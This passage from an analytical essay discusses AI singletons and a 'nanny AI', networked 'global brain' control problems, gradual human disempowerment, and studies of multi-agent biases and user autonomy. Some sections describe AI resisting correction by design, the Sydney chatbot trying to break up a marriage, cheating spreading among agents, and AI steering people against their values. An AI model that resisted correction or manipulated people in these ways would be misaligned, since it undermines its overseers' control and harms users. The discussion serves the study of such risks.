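The nanny would be a *singleton*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and has effective control over major matters such as taxation and territory.

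A singleton can take many forms, including a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom suggests that it could even exist without a central institution, if everyone came to accept the same basic values, or a moral code whose followers favour one another and so give outsiders a reason to join. A singleton also does not have to run everything. It might enforce a few background conditions and leave its inhabitants to pursue their own goals, as people do in a liberal democracy.

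All singletons can solve global coordination problems. Bostrom's examples of these problems include arms races, a race to colonise space that would burn up resources everyone could have shared, and a state that uses a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else. Suppose two rival countries each spend £100 billion a year on weapons that cancel each other out. Neither dares to stop first, but a singleton could make them stop together, and both would gain.

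A singleton's great weakness is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When one country is badly run today, its people can emigrate, its competitors may overtake it, and reformers can point to somewhere better. Under a bad singleton, there would be nowhere else to go, no competitors, and no better place to point to. With good enough surveillance, it might also last forever. Bostrom nevertheless thinks that intelligent life from Earth will probably form a singleton eventually.

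The risk of relying on a single authority depends on how far the damage from a mistake would spread. Suppose 20 independent regions each have a 5% chance of making a catastrophic mistake this century, and a world authority would also have a 5% chance. If a mistake harms only the region that makes it, the regions are safer. On average one of them will fail and the others can help it, whereas the authority has a 5% chance of ruining everybody. But if a single mistake can kill everyone, as the release of an engineered plague might, the chance of disaster is 64% with 20 regions and 5% with one authority.

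A world authority might well be more careless than a region, or deliberately cruel. Still, the comparison explains why so much of Goertzel's case depends on small groups becoming more dangerous. It also suggests a limit to that case, since the danger of plagues is a good reason for a worldwide rule about dangerous viruses but not much of a reason for a worldwide goal that also covers schools and farming. Rules for a market of AI agents could deal with some of the smaller harms.

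### Who could correct the goal

An explicit goal has the advantage that people can read it and change it. Anyone who finds a room too hot can turn down the thermostat, but a wolf population has no setting that people can adjust.

Goertzel expected this to be fairly easy with an AGI like OpenCog, whose designers write its goals into it. He thought it might be much harder with a copy of the human brain whose designers barely understood how it worked. Today's leading AI systems are closer to the brain copy. Their developers can write down the goals they want and train a neural network to follow them, but they can't simply read off the goals the network has learned. A global brain with such a system at its centre might pursue a slightly different goal from the one in its published charter.

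The nanny would also resist correction by design. Its inhibition against changing its goals is meant to stop it from drifting, but would also apply when its makers realised they had made a mistake. Suppose it decides that "involuntary death" includes mountain accidents, and closes the Alps. If climbers object that it has misunderstood, it is supposed to listen to thoughtful people, but it might conclude that people who risk their lives climbing aren't thoughtful. Goertzel acknowledges that the nanny could misinterpret even the goal of being open to correction, and says the question is whether the alternatives are any better.

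Alignment Forum's *Nanny AI* summarises a related objection from the AI researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argued that making a nanny safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a fully safe AI. If so, the nanny would give people little extra time, because they would have to do the difficult work before switching it on. Goertzel answered a similar complaint by saying that the hardest problem is preserving an AI's goals while it radically improves itself, and that the nanny wouldn't improve itself that way. He is right that this removes one problem, but somebody would still have to specify the goals correctly for a machine that commanded the world's robots from the start.

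The developers could also secretly program the nanny to obey only them. Goertzel thought the likelihood that others would capture and torture them for the password might deter them. This is an odd safeguard, because a successful torturer could take control of the world. His other suggestion, to develop the nanny through an open, international and democratic process, is much better, but it requires a good deal of the cooperation that the nanny was supposed to make unnecessary.

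### Networks on and off the leash

A network without a common goal could be dangerous too. Schneider set out the risks in lectures in Lisbon in 2024, with what she calls the Global Brain Argument:

1. AI improves until some systems are "hyperintelligent". These could be superintelligences, or "savants" that far exceed people in some ways and fall short in others.
2. One or more of these systems becomes a global brain, with an integrated presence across the internet that includes, or cooperates with, the leading apps and search engines.
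3. People become nodes in the global brain, sending it information and receiving feedback.
4. If all this happens, these people are part of a global brain.

Schneider considers the first and third premises already true. Chatbots are savants, and social media users are nodes, because their clicks affect what they see next, which affects what they click on. The fourth premise is close to a definition, so the argument depends mostly on the second. When she finished the written version in January 2025, she wasn't sure whether that premise was true yet, but she expected it to be within five to ten years.

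She distinguishes a "leashed in" global brain, which an organisation controls, from an autonomous one, which frames its own goals and acts on them. Some systems might be a bit of both. Her definition requires a global brain to be at least one of the two, so it leaves out the kind Heylighen has in mind, which no organisation controls and which may not act as an agent at all. By her definition, a world that ran on Wikipedia and e-mail wouldn't have a global brain.

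Controlling a global brain protects people from the network, but not from whoever controls it. Schneider points out that a worldwide system of sensors could warn of floods and epidemics, but a government could also use it to track its critics.

People could also lose control of a global brain. Schneider and Kyle Kilian call this the *megasystem control problem*. Different organisations build AI systems, often to compete with one another, and each organisation tests only its own. Nobody has the authority to control what the systems do together. For example, one company's AI might raise the price of flood insurance in a riverside town. Another company's AI, which trades property, might then sell its houses there. A third might write a news story about falling house prices, which the first treats as a sign of risk, so it raises the insurance price again. Each AI would have worked as intended,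 but people would be leaving the town, and no company could solve the problem by correcting its own system.

Inspectors may not even know which systems to examine. A single app can belong to several networks that use its data for different purposes, and some of those networks may be secret. Schneider calls this the *network identification problem*. It also weakens the case for an explicit goal, because inspectors can't check a network's goal if they don't know which systems belong to the network.

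Her evidence that networks might develop goals of their own is thin. She cites a simulated game of hide-and-seek run by OpenAI, in which teams of AIs learned to stockpile objects to gain an advantage. The tactic was surprising, but the goal came from the game. She also cites Sydney, the erratic personality of an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Sydney shows that a single system can surprise its makers, which is only indirect evidence about networks.

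### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that doesn't require a network to have any goals. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and these systems need people to do the work. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been there. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. States funded by oil can give their citizens less attention, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies might be similar.

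People could lose influence this way while getting richer. Consumer spending is about 70% of the US economy, so most firms have to make things people want. Suppose AI makes an economy 20 times larger, and people's spending doubles. They can buy twice as much, but their spending has fallen from 70% of the economy to 7%, and most firms now work for someone or something else. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. In the *absolute* kind, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems outbid them.

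Culture could change in a similar way. A harmful ideology has usually had some natural limit, because it needs living followers to spread it. AI systems could keep spreading an ideology even while it ruined the people who believed it.

All of this can happen without any AI seizing power or disobeying its owner. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have, and a government automates its army because its rivals have. The companies then use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further automation easier.

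A central AGI with the explicit goal of protecting people might not solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues don't discuss Goertzel's nanny, but they warn that using one system to protect people from another can simply move the risk from one system to the other. If the state supports everyone out of taxes on AI, for example, people no longer depend on employers, but they now depend on a state that doesn't need them. A nanny would be an extreme case of this, since people would depend on it for nearly everything while it needed almost nothing from them.

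*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing their influence and having no realistic way to ever restore it. By this definition, a nanny that people could dismiss would not permanently disempower them, however much it did for them, but Goertzel's nanny might, because it hands over to another AI.

Kulveit and colleagues would rather measure how much influence people still have, limit what AI systems may own and decide, and strengthen democracy, perhaps with AI delegates that argue for each person's interests. They expect the limits to be stopgaps, since companies and countries that ignored them would gain an advantage. They also call for research on "ecosystem alignment", or keeping a whole civilisation of people and machines in line with human values. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

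Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' forecast contains feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down, as though society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise, fight over AI and change its course, perhaps long before the most powerful systems arrive. This is a fair criticism, but Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, and argued that AI-run police and surveillance could make it much harder. If they are right, protest would work best early, while governments still need the protesters.

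### Looking for goals that nobody set

A central goal would be more useful if networks tended to develop bad goals by themselves. To find out whether they do, researchers need a way to recognise such goals. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as an agent if we can correctly predict what it does by assuming that it rationally pursues a single goal.

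They illustrate this with a common AI design that has two parts, an actor and a critic. A restaurant can work the same way. The cook makes whatever the taster says the diners will like, and the taster tries only to predict the diners' opinions accurately. Neither is trying to please the diners, but the restaurant as a whole behaves as if it were. If the diners stop liking garlic, the taster's predictions change, and then the cook changes the food.

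Under this test, anything can count as an agent if its goal is empty enough. A brick, for example, behaves exactly like an agent that doesn't care what happens. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore distinguish trivial agents from those that respond differently in different circumstances.

So a whole can have a goal that neither of its parts has. But engineers designed the actor and critic to produce that result, just as the restaurant's owner hired the cook and the taster. We don't yet know whether a large network would develop such a goal by accident. Jørgensen and colleagues tested their method on different voting systems and found that it could measure how far each one turned the voters into a single agent. They haven't applied it to anything like the internet.

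Experiments with language models have found collective biases, which are weaker than implicit goals. A bias is an implicit goal only if the agents restore it after a disturbance. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that when agents coordinate, they can strengthen their individual biases, reverse them, or create a new one. The effect depends on group size, so a developer who tested the agents individually or in a small group could easily miss it.

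A larger group doesn't necessarily act more like one mind, either. Before his main experiments with the guessing game, Riedl ran 7,150 games with groups of three to 15 agents, and each extra agent cut the odds of success by about 8%. The cheating that spread through Vaid's networks didn't last into the next problem. These results suggest that networks can acquire bad habits that nobody chose. We still lack evidence that they form lasting goals, but gradual disempowerment requires only the bad habits.

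### Freedom under an organised mind

Even a well-chosen goal could reduce people's freedom somewhat. In the 2011 IEET interview, Goertzel suspected that a well-organised mind would leave people less free than a chaotic environment does.

Heylighen replied that the environment isn't all that chaotic. People speak the language of those around them, eat with forks and live in houses with roofs, mostly without considering alternatives. He estimated that they get more than 99.9% of their beliefs and attitudes from others. Culture is difficult to question because it works unconsciously, whereas a global brain could record the information behind each suggestion and show its reasons. People who wanted to decide for themselves could study the reasons and look further down the list of options, and everybody else could take the first one. In Heylighen's view, people would have as much freedom as they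 wanted.

He is right that influence is nothing new, but cultural influence isn't usually aimed at anyone in particular. If you start eating with your hands, your relatives may complain, but nobody will run a thousand experiments to find out which argument makes you pick up a fork. An AGI with an explicit goal could do that for every person on Earth. The reasons it gave would help only if they were its real ones, and a mind can be sincerely wrong about its reasons, as TJ was when she blamed her eyesight for her trouble with the blocks.

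Goertzel also worried that a society dominated by the global brain might produce fewer stubborn questioners like him and Heylighen, who had grown up before it had much influence. He wasn't sure of this, because the internet also helps eccentrics find each other, such as speakers of Lojban, a language based on formal logic. But he thought the global brain might give more freedom to the few people who wanted it, while discouraging nearly everyone else from wanting it.

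In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although this may be because different people were giving ratings.

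The ratings themselves are a bigger problem for Heylighen. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that put their independence at risk. Some had asked Claude to write their romantic messages word for word and tell them when to send each one. Some who sent messages Claude had written later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". So people who get as much freedom as they want at the time may later wish they had kept more.
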